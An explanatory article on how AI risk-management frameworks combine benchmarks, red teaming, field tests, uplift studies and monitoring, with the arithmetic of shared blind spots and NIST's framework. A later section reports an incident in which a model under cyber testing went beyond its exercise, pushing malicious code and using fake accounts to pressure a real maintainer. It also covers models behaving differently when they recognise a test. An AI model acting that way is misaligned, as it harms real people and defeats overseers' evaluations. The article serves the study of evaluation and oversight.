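# Risk-management frameworks that combine several testing and evaluation methods for AI systems

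## What each evaluation method can show, and why frameworks use several

A risk-management framework for artificial intelligence sets out how an organisation should find the harms an AI system could cause, estimate how likely and serious they are, and decide what to do about them. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies all publish such frameworks. Some are legally binding, many are voluntary, and many are still drafts. All of them depend on evaluation, because managing a system's risks requires knowing how the system behaves.

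Five evaluation methods recur in these documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a program usually runs and scores. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. In a field test, evaluators observe people using the system in realistic conditions. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the system. Post-deployment monitoring collects evidence about a system's behaviour and effects after release. Frameworks use more than one method mainly because each misses whole classes of failure.

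### One chatbot, five methods

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later explained that Air Canada did not allow this. The refund dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it in the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. It is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI, as the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, but an AI chatbot can make the same mistake.

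An airline chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies, could get a fare rule wrong. A customer could talk it into issuing a refund that the policy forbids or showing someone else's booking. It could serve some customers well and fail to help others. It could also work as designed and still leave people worse off than the old help page did.

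A benchmark is well suited to catching the wrong fare rule. The airline writes a few hundred questions, takes the correct answers from its own policies, and has a program mark the replies after every update. This costs little, and it could have caught the bereavement error if someone had included a question about applying after the flight.

Conversations are harder to benchmark than single questions because someone has to play the customer. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service, a second language model plays the customer, and a program then checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people, keeping the same 165 tasks and the same chatbot. The chatbot succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time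 with simulated customers, who were too easy to serve because they gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. People also judged 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures to be successes, and about a third of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. People can be wrong too, since a customer who gets a forbidden refund may well call it a success, but disagreement this frequent means the automatic score measures something narrower than good service.

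Red teaming is useful for testing how the chatbot handles customers who try to cheat. A tester can claim to be a supervisor, paste in a fake policy, or try a different approach after a refusal. These attempts could show the airline that its chatbot can leak a booking. They would show much less about how often ordinary customers get bad advice, because testers do not behave like ordinary customers.

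The airline also needs to watch people use the system. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world settings, notes that usability studies reveal confusion and points where users give up, which simple benchmarks cannot detect. They can also show which users are struggling. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Among American participants, it succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% by speakers of African American Vernacular English. For those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. The participants were acting out written tasks, so the study falls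 short of a field test, in which customers would have real flights to catch.

None of this shows whether the chatbot improves on what came before. To test that, the airline could run an uplift study, in which it randomly assigns some customers to the chatbot and others to the help page and telephone queue, then counts how many in each group end up with the right ticket. The random assignment allows a causal conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such trials from benchmarks, which involve no randomised participants, and from red teaming, whose participants do not represent the population of users.

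The same comparison matters for misuse. If a red-teamer gets the chatbot to explain how to game the refund policy, but a web search turns up the same trick in a minute, the chatbot has added very little. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely including a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools.

Post-deployment monitoring can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, a log of real conversations can show a customer trapped in a loop with a chatbot, which a benchmark of single questions cannot. These loops are common enough that California has legislated about them. From 1 January 2027, businesses there must try to connect such a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). However, monitoring finds failures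 only after real customers have suffered them, and some failures look fine in the log. Moffatt learned of the error later, from employees, so the chat record alone might have looked like good service.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People in the field use these words loosely, and some say "evaluation" when they mean a benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to define them in an early outline of a voluntary standard, *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025). Evaluation is the broadest term there, covering any documented determination of how far a system meets stated criteria, whether the findings are numbers or descriptions. Testing is a kind of evaluation in which the evaluator determines a measurable property by a specified, repeatable procedure. The benchmark of fare questions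 is therefore a test, while a set of interviews with bereaved customers is an evaluation that would hardly count as a test.

Verification and validation are both kinds of evaluation. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it meets the needs of a particular intended use. If the airline's specification tells the builders to use last year's fare rules, a chatbot that follows those rules passes verification but fails validation. Validation therefore requires knowing who will use the system and for what, and the company that built the underlying model often doesn't know this. NIST abbreviates test, evaluation, verification and validation as TEVV.

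Evaluators also need to distinguish between a model and a system. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with other components so that people can use it. The airline's system includes a chat window, written instructions to the model, a search tool for policy pages, access to bookings, and a way of handing the customer to a person. The same model can be used in many different systems. A developer's tests on the model do not examine the airline's booking tool, which may be the source of a leak. NIST similarly warns that if an organisation assesses the security of only the model, its findings exclude the surrounding infrastructure and do not describe the security of the system.

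### Strengths and limits

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers best | Typical blind spot | Cost | Stage of the life cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Tasks and a scoring rule | How often does the system get this kind of task right? | Anything outside the task set; real users' behaviour | Low once it exists | Development, and after each update |
| Red teaming | Skilled attackers, time, access | Can someone make it fail, and how? | How often it fails in ordinary use | High, less so when programs do the attacking | Before release and after major changes |
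| Field test | Intended users and a working system | What happens when these people use it? | Rare events and determined attackers | Medium to high | Late development or limited release |
| Uplift study | Participants and a comparison group without the system | How much difference does the system make? | Tasks outside the experiment; later versions of the system | High | Usually before wide release |
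| Post-deployment monitoring | Logs, complaints and staff to study them | What is going wrong in actual use? | Failures that leave no trace; harm it detects has already begun | Moderate but continuous | After release |

Cost also affects which methods organisations choose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes red teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive options but relies on benchmarks because they are cheap and widely available. Many organisations probably make the same trade-off without documenting it.

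The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap" between models' results before release and their behaviour in the world. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the answer by a shortcut. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one experiment, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

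Red teaming avoids some of this because testers can design inputs for a system's particular weak points and look for the worst case, whereas a benchmark gives every system the same tasks. But red-teaming results are hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues report that what a red team finds can depend on its make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. They also warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, since bugs often escape detection, especially when the team has little access or money.

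A clean test result is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100. The chance that 300 independent test conversations all come out clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a clean result is decent evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 100. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same test comes out clean 99.7% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a failure that rare. Testers would need about 300,000 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%.

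Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, formalizes this boundary by calculating the largest factor by which one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. Above a certain rate of harm, a benchmark of modest size can certify safety to a stated standard, and a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Below that rate, no feasible benchmark is large enough to certify safety. Kaur checked eight existing sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The argument also applies to red teaming, where the number of successful attacks matters less than whether the search would give different results on a safe system and an unsafe one. The warning is therefore right about rare failures and about any search whose ability to distinguish safe from unsafe systems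 is unknown, but a clean result can be evidence against common failures.

### Risk, and where test results enter

Rare failures matter because risk, as Bengio and colleagues define it, combines the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. In an invented example for the airline, wrong fare advice occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 and costs $650 each time, which comes to 65 cents per conversation. A leak of the whole customer database occurs in one conversation out of 10 million and costs $20 million, which comes to $2 per conversation. The leak is the larger risk by this measure, but 1,000 test conversations have only about one chance in 10,000 of containing it, compared with a 63% chance of containing at least one piece of wrong fare advice.

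Critics reasonably object to calculating risk by multiplying probability by severity. An organisation may refuse to accept some harms however unlikely they are, and many AI risks have no reliable probability estimate. A benchmark score does not provide one. If a model answers 80% of questions about fraud correctly, the score measures its ability, but someone still has to estimate how many people would use that ability, how successful they would be, and what they would have done without it.

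Frameworks make this estimating part of a cycle, usually with steps close to identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring risks. The names and grouping of the steps vary. Bengio and colleagues, for example, combine analysis and evaluation, call treatment "mitigation", and put governance (who is responsible for what) at the centre. Each step uses test results for a different purpose.

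To identify risks, the airline collects complaints about older chatbots, consults staff who handle refunds, and lets a red team test the chatbot however it chooses. A single odd conversation is useful here, even if it is rare. The airline then analyses each risk by estimating its likelihood and severity. How often a failure occurs matters at this stage, so benchmark error rates, field tests and uplift studies are more useful than a striking anecdote.

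Next the airline evaluates the risk, which here means comparing the estimate with a limit it has already set. Unlike evaluating a system, which produces findings, this produces a judgement about what is acceptable, and no test can supply that. A 2% error rate may be tolerable for seat requests but not for medical assistance on board.

If the risk is too high, the airline can treat it by fixing the chatbot, restricting what it may do, or withdrawing it. Evaluators then have to repeat the relevant tests, because the earlier results describe the chatbot before it was changed. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk. Monitoring shows whether the risk estimates hold up in use, and any new failures go through the process from the start.

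*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, ties the cycle to explicit go/no-go decisions about developing or releasing a model. It adds that developers should keep tracking important risks they cannot yet measure. These risks are easy to neglect because a team with many benchmark scores will tend to manage the risks those scores measure.

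Monitoring also needs planning. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, warns that some questions cannot be answered after release if nobody designed the data collection to answer them. An airline that stores complaints but not the number of conversations can never calculate an error rate.

### What "layered" can mean

Layered evaluation is the planned use of several methods so that one can catch what another misses. In practice, the term covers three different plans, and a framework may call for only one of them.

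An airline can use several methods to evaluate one risk, such as a benchmark, a red team and a review of complaints to check for wrongful refunds. It can also evaluate at several levels, including the model alone, the system with its booking tools, and how customers use it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two of these levels by separating evaluations of what a system can do from evaluations of its effects on people in real settings. The airline can also evaluate at several stages, during development, before release and afterwards. Rerunning one benchmark every three months covers several points in time but only one method and one level, and applying three methods to the model alone doesn't test the airline's refund tool.

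Nubank, a digital bank with a large business in Brazil, combines simulations and live trials to evaluate its card-service chatbot (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026, *Screen Before You Serve*). It first tests new versions on simulated customers. Versions that meet a criterion fixed in advance become eligible for a live trial, which compares the new version's results with the old one's among real customers. The team screened 29 configurations of models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In the live trial, the selected model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

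This result is compatible with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that simulated customers make a chatbot look better than it is, because Nubank used simulation to compare versions and took the final figures from real customers. A simulator can overrate every version and still rank them in roughly the right order. Simulated and live scores correlated highly for four earlier versions of the chatbot, although four is a small sample. The simulation also answered the chatbot's requests to the bank's software with invented data, so it could not reveal faults in that software. The headline measure has the same weakness as the Air Canada log, because a customer who believes a wrong answer may also finish without asking for a person.

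The two methods at Nubank are worth using together because they fail in different ways. A second method adds much less when it shares the first one's weakness.

Layers of evaluation are easy to confuse with layers of safeguards, an approach usually called defence-in-depth. Bengio and colleagues give the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together substantially reduce infection. For the chatbot, the safeguards might be a model trained to refuse improper requests, a filter on its replies, and a rule that a person must approve any refund above $200. These safeguards prevent harm even if nobody studies them, whereas evaluation produces evidence, which helps prevent harm only when someone acts on it. If the airline ignores its evaluation results, the chatbot remains as dangerous as before, but without any evaluation the airline can't know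 whether its safeguards have made the chatbot safe.

Monitoring can serve as a safeguard or as evidence, depending on what the organisation does with it. An alarm that stops a conversation when the chatbot starts to reveal another passenger's details is a safeguard, and the record of how often it went off is evidence. Under the California rule that PYMNTS describes, the call back protects the customer, and the airline can count the calls to learn how often people get stuck with its chatbot.

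## How much assurance a second method adds

Engineers who build railway signals, aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems rarely rely on one method to check their software, because people can die when it fails. They had to decide how much assurance a second check adds long before AI chatbots were evaluated, and they have both modelled and tested the effect of combining methods. The central result is a short piece of algebra that applies to a benchmark and a red team as readily as to code inspection.

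### The arithmetic of two misses

Call the two methods A and B. For a particular fault x, let a(x) be the chance that A misses it and b(x) the chance that B does. If A's luck with that fault has no bearing on B's, the chance that both miss it is a(x) times b(x). An evaluator doesn't know in advance which faults a system has, so the useful figure is an average over all the faults it might have, weighted by how likely each one is. With E standing for that average:

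P(both miss) = E[ab]

The covariance of a and b measures whether they rise and fall together from fault to fault. By definition it equals E[ab] − E[a]E[b], so:

P(both miss) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Most people would calculate the product E[a]E[b]. If each method misses one fault in ten, they would expect one in 100 to escape both. The covariance corrects this estimate. It is positive when the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. In these three invented cases, each method misses 10% of faults on average.

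| Case | How the misses fall | E[a]E[b] | Cov(a, b) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | A's hard faults are no harder than others for B | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Shared blind spot | 5% of faults are invisible to both; other misses are independent | 1% | +4.26% | 5.26% |
| Opposite strengths | A misses 18% of one half of the faults and 2% of the other half; B does the reverse | 1% | −0.64% | 0.36% |

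The airline's two methods could share a blind spot if the benchmark's answer key and the human reviewers' instructions both came from an outdated fare sheet. Both methods would then miss the 5% of faults that the sheet hides. For each method to miss 10% of faults on average, it must also miss 5.26% of the remaining faults, and both miss 0.28% of those. Together, the two methods therefore miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526², or about 5.3%, of all faults. A third method that relied on the same fare sheet would reduce this only to 5.01%, and adding more such methods could not bring it below 5%.

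Suppose half the faults are wrong answers to ordinary questions and half are leaks that only a hostile customer would trigger. The benchmark misses 2% of the wrong answers and 18% of the leaks, while the red team misses 18% of the wrong answers and 2% of the leaks. Together, they miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, of each kind. Two independent runs of the benchmark would miss 1.64% of all faults, more than four times as many. This is the formal case for combining methods with different strengths.

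Two methods can be independent on each fault and still tend to miss the same faults. If A has missed a fault, the fault is probably a difficult one, so B is more likely to miss it too. With the shared blind spot, the chance that B misses a fault is 10% overall but 53% if A has missed it.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

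Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program already tested several million times.

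Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The programmers seem to have made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at a computer's limited precision. Others remembered only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. A shared education does not explain the common faults, because all those the researchers had analysed involved versions from both universities. The programmer with the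 most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not hold elsewhere. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini seem right to say in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that separately developed versions bring some gain in reliability, but that experts disagree about how much.

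For extremely reliable software, the gain from a second method may be impossible to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such software. The difficulty is the same as in measuring rare harms from a chatbot, but worse, because double failures are even rarer than single ones.

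### Combining ways of finding faults

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended this reasoning from programs to the methods used to find faults in them, and derived the covariance formula above. They also showed that when some faults are harder to find than others, a second run of the same method finds fewer new faults than independence would suggest. Two runs of A miss E[a²] of the faults, which exceeds the E[a]² expected under independence by the variance of a.

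If two runs of method A would leave as many faults as two runs of method B, and the methods differ in which faults they are likely to miss, then one run of each leaves fewer faults than two runs of either. This holds even when the covariance is positive, meaning that faults one method is likely to miss tend to be ones the other is likely to miss too.

Their data came from an earlier laboratory experiment on railway-signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, then had 27 students look for them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. The share of students who missed a fault gives an estimate of a(x) or b(x), from which the model predicts the share of faults that different pairs would miss:

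| Program | Two code checks | Two rounds of testing | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

In program 2 the two methods had partly opposite strengths. 15% of the code checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did best.

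However, the experiment's design favoured combining the methods. The researchers chose only faults that either method could in principle find, which excluded any that both were bound to miss. They also kept the two methods separate in the laboratory, whereas at real signalling contractors they had seen that the methods were not independent.

Repeating a strong method can be a better choice than adding a weak one. Littlewood and colleagues considered a new program in which half the faults belonged to a class that testing finds easily. They estimated that two rounds of testing would miss 19.2% of the program's faults, while one round of each method would miss 19.4%, despite the negative covariance. The difference is tiny, and the estimate somewhat favors repetition because it ignores differences between faults of the same class.

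These figures also count every fault equally. The same algebra works if each fault is weighted by the share of failures it causes, but a different pair of methods may then be best. To measure risk, the weights should also reflect severity. A pair of methods that misses only 1% of the airline chatbot's faults still leaves a serious risk if one of those faults leaks the whole customer database.

Evaluators of AI systems could collect similar data. The airline could plant known faults in a test copy of its chatbot, such as an old baggage rule or a booking tool that skips the identity check, and record which methods catch which faults. The results would give a rough estimate of the covariance, at least for the kinds of fault that someone thinks of planting.

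### Two arguments for one claim

Regulators usually have to judge a whole system, and a count of faults isn't enough for that. One approach is a two-legged safety argument, in which two lines of evidence support the same claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an example in which the claim is that a safety system fails fewer than one in 1,000 of the times it has to act.

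The argument combines a long run of tests without a failure with formal verification, a logical demonstration that the program meets its specification. Testing depends on an oracle, which is a way of telling whether each output is right, and verification depends on the specification; either may be wrong. These doubts are probably related, since people who misunderstood the task when they wrote the specification may also have misunderstood it when they built the oracle.

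Littlewood and Wright express an expert's beliefs as probabilities and update them on the evidence. In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right. The oracle has a 50% chance of being wrong if the specification is wrong, but only a 12.5% chance if the specification is right. Successful verification alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and 4,602 tests without a failure leave 7.4%. Both together leave 6.2%, so adding verification to testing reduces the doubt by only about one percentage point. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would give 0.9%.

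The paper's main evidence for two legs is a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and both together leave 4.5%. The example oddly assumes that the oracle is more likely to be wrong when the specification is right (62%) than when the specification is wrong (29%). The paper describes the covariance between oracle errors and specification errors as positive, but its own probabilities make it negative. Reversing only the sign of the covariance in the paper's formula raises the doubt left by both legs to about 9%. Most of the improvement in this example therefore depends on each leg's weakness being less likely when the other's is present.

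Supporting evidence can even lower confidence. In another of their examples, the expert starts 80.0% confident in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so an expert who had already seen the tests would become less confident on learning that verification had succeeded.

This happens because a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The model assumes that any program will pass verification against a wrong specification, while almost no program except a perfect one can pass against a correct specification. This expert believes that only about one program in 100 is perfect. If the specification is wrong, the oracle very probably is too, and the clean tests mean little.

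Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs like these, and they leave open whether the effect occurs in practice. But the reasoning is familiar. If a student gets a perfect score on an extremely hard exam, the examiner may wonder whether the questions leaked. A perfect score on an AI safety benchmark can raise the same suspicion, which should extend to any other test that uses the same material.

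### When models grade models

Some engineers hoped to use N-version programming as a shortcut in testing. They would run two versions of a program on a huge number of inputs and accept any output on which both agreed, so they wouldn't have to work out the right answers themselves. Developers of AI systems now do something similar when they have one language model grade another's answers. Both methods can miss shared mistakes, and a grader tends to approve a mistake it would have made itself.

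*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

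Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing a grader from a different company therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

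Kim and colleagues then used a strong model's answers as the answer key. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In a hypothetical example, the airline's chatbot gets 20 questions wrong, and the grader would get ten of those wrong too. At Helm's rate of agreement, the grader would approve six of the wrong answers, about twice as many as if the errors matched only by chance. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and grader against correct answers, which the airline could do by having staff mark a sample.

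The study doesn't provide the covariance between two AI evaluation methods. Its main measure is how often two models make the same mistake on questions they both got wrong, which is relevant to grading but not to two models that search separately for faults. Some of the agreement could also come from errors in the answer key, since two good models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. The models are also old now, but if accuracy does make models' mistakes more similar, the problem may be worse among today's models.

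### A model that recognises the test

Shared errors between models matter mainly when a model does the grading, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could weaken every method that relies on observing a model's behaviour. If a model refuses harmful requests only when it suspects a test, a benchmark, a red team and a set of simulated customers can all miss the problem. For that fault, a(x) and b(x) are both close to one, even if the methods seem very different. Evaluation awareness is therefore a potential common-cause failure, a single cause that makes several methods miss the same problem.

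Some methods probably give the model more clues than others that it is being tested. A multiple-choice question about poisons looks more like a test than a real customer's request to change a flight. However, a model can also mistake real people for part of a test.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating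 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

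The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Here the model behaved badly while reasoning that the people were not real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. They are right not to dismiss it as play-acting, because the model attacked real people in the original incident.

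Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Repeating the replay cannot settle this because, under either explanation, the model would attack less whenever it can tell it is in a replay. The evaluators would need a far more convincing replay or another kind of evidence.

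### Evidence that fails differently

One reply to the problem is that records of real use fail in different ways than tests do. When the airline studies conversations with actual customers, the chatbot has no test to notice. Records can also reveal behavior that a test was not designed to detect. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the Mythos 5 incident by noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The exercise tested whether the model could capture the data, but the transfers revealed what else it was doing.

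But records help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during earlier cyber evaluations. Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts among about 141,000, and this scan found three incidents. It missed a fourth, in a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across only later, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR.

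Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence against further incidents that left such signs and that Claude could recognise as serious. It is weaker evidence against behaviour that Claude would wrongly consider harmless, because a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models.

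The four incidents also show that real conditions don't fully remove evaluation awareness. In each one, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Interpretability offers a different kind of evidence. Researchers study a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and some build monitors that check them for signs of trouble. The activations could reveal that a model has classified its situation as a test, even if it doesn't write this down.

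Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the need for such monitors is growing. Monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

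Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have shown more promise, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

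Even an unreliable monitor could be a valuable addition if its misses are unrelated to those of the other methods. The two methods with a shared blind spot together miss 5.26% of faults. Adding a monitor that independently misses half of all faults would cut this to 2.6%, while adding a third method with the same blind spot would cut it only to 5.01%. In practice, the monitor's misses may not be so independent. Researchers have to calibrate it on known examples of bad behaviour, and if those examples all come from behavioural tests, the monitor may not detect what the tests missed.

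## NIST's general framework and its guides to single methods

An organisation that combines evaluation methods has to decide which ones to use, for which risks and in what order. In the United States, NIST has published voluntary guidance meant to help organisations make these decisions themselves. Its general framework covers all of AI risk management, and its later documents, several of them still drafts, cover how to plan an evaluation and how to carry out particular kinds.

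### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has numbered outcomes, which describe what an organisation should achieve but mostly leave the method open. Under Measure 2.10, for example, the organisation examines and documents the privacy risk of its system.

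Under the Govern function, the organisation decides who answers for AI risks, trains those people, and plans how often to review its risk-management process. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The airline in the earlier examples would use this function to give someone the authority to take the chatbot offline.

In the map function, the organisation works out who will use the system, for what, and what could go wrong, including in components it buys from others. It records how much risk it will tolerate and estimates the likelihood and size of each impact from evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. For any airline, the Moffatt case would count as such a report. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision, so it can reject a system before testing it.

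The Measure function covers evaluation. Under Manage, the organisation then ranks the risks it has mapped and measured, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and plans how to monitor the system after release.

The functions resemble the usual risk-management cycle, but NIST does not require a fixed order. It expects most organisations to set up their governance, start with the map function, and then move back and forth between the functions. It also lets them pursue only some of the outcomes, depending on their resources.

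### Choosing measurements, and recording what is missing

Under Measure 1.1, organisations choose ways of measuring the risks they have mapped, starting with the most significant. They also document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The airline's record might look like this:

| Risk | Chosen evaluation | What stays unmeasured | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fare advice | Benchmark of fare questions | Advice on fares introduced last week | Staff have not written the questions |
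| Leak of another customer's booking | Red teaming of the whole system | How often a leak would occur in ordinary use | Too rare to count in any affordable test |
| Customers abandoning refunds the airline owes them | Interviews and a trial with customers | People who never contact the airline | No record of them exists |

Without such a record, a manager who sees no bad results for booking leaks could easily conclude that leaks are rare. The record is even more useful if it separates the risks the airline will not measure from those it cannot measure, which NIST groups in one sentence. The airline can add the missing fare questions in an afternoon, but no amount of staff time will let it count an event that happens once in 10 million conversations.

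An organisation that tried to achieve all the outcomes in NIST's framework would need several methods, although NIST does not list a required combination. NIST says organisations should test systems before deployment and regularly during operation. It also says they should measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, monitor the system's behaviour in production, and make sure that any evaluation with human participants represents the relevant population.

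NIST also advises organisations to consider how far each type of measurement provides "unique and meaningful information". This is the nearest the core comes to covariance, or whether a second method misses the same faults as the first, and it offers no way to calculate it. Under Measure 2.13, organisations evaluate how well their own testing and evaluation processes work, and planting known faults in a copy of the chatbot would be a good way to do that. An airline that did this could find that its red team and its benchmark catch almost the same faults, and spend the money on something else.

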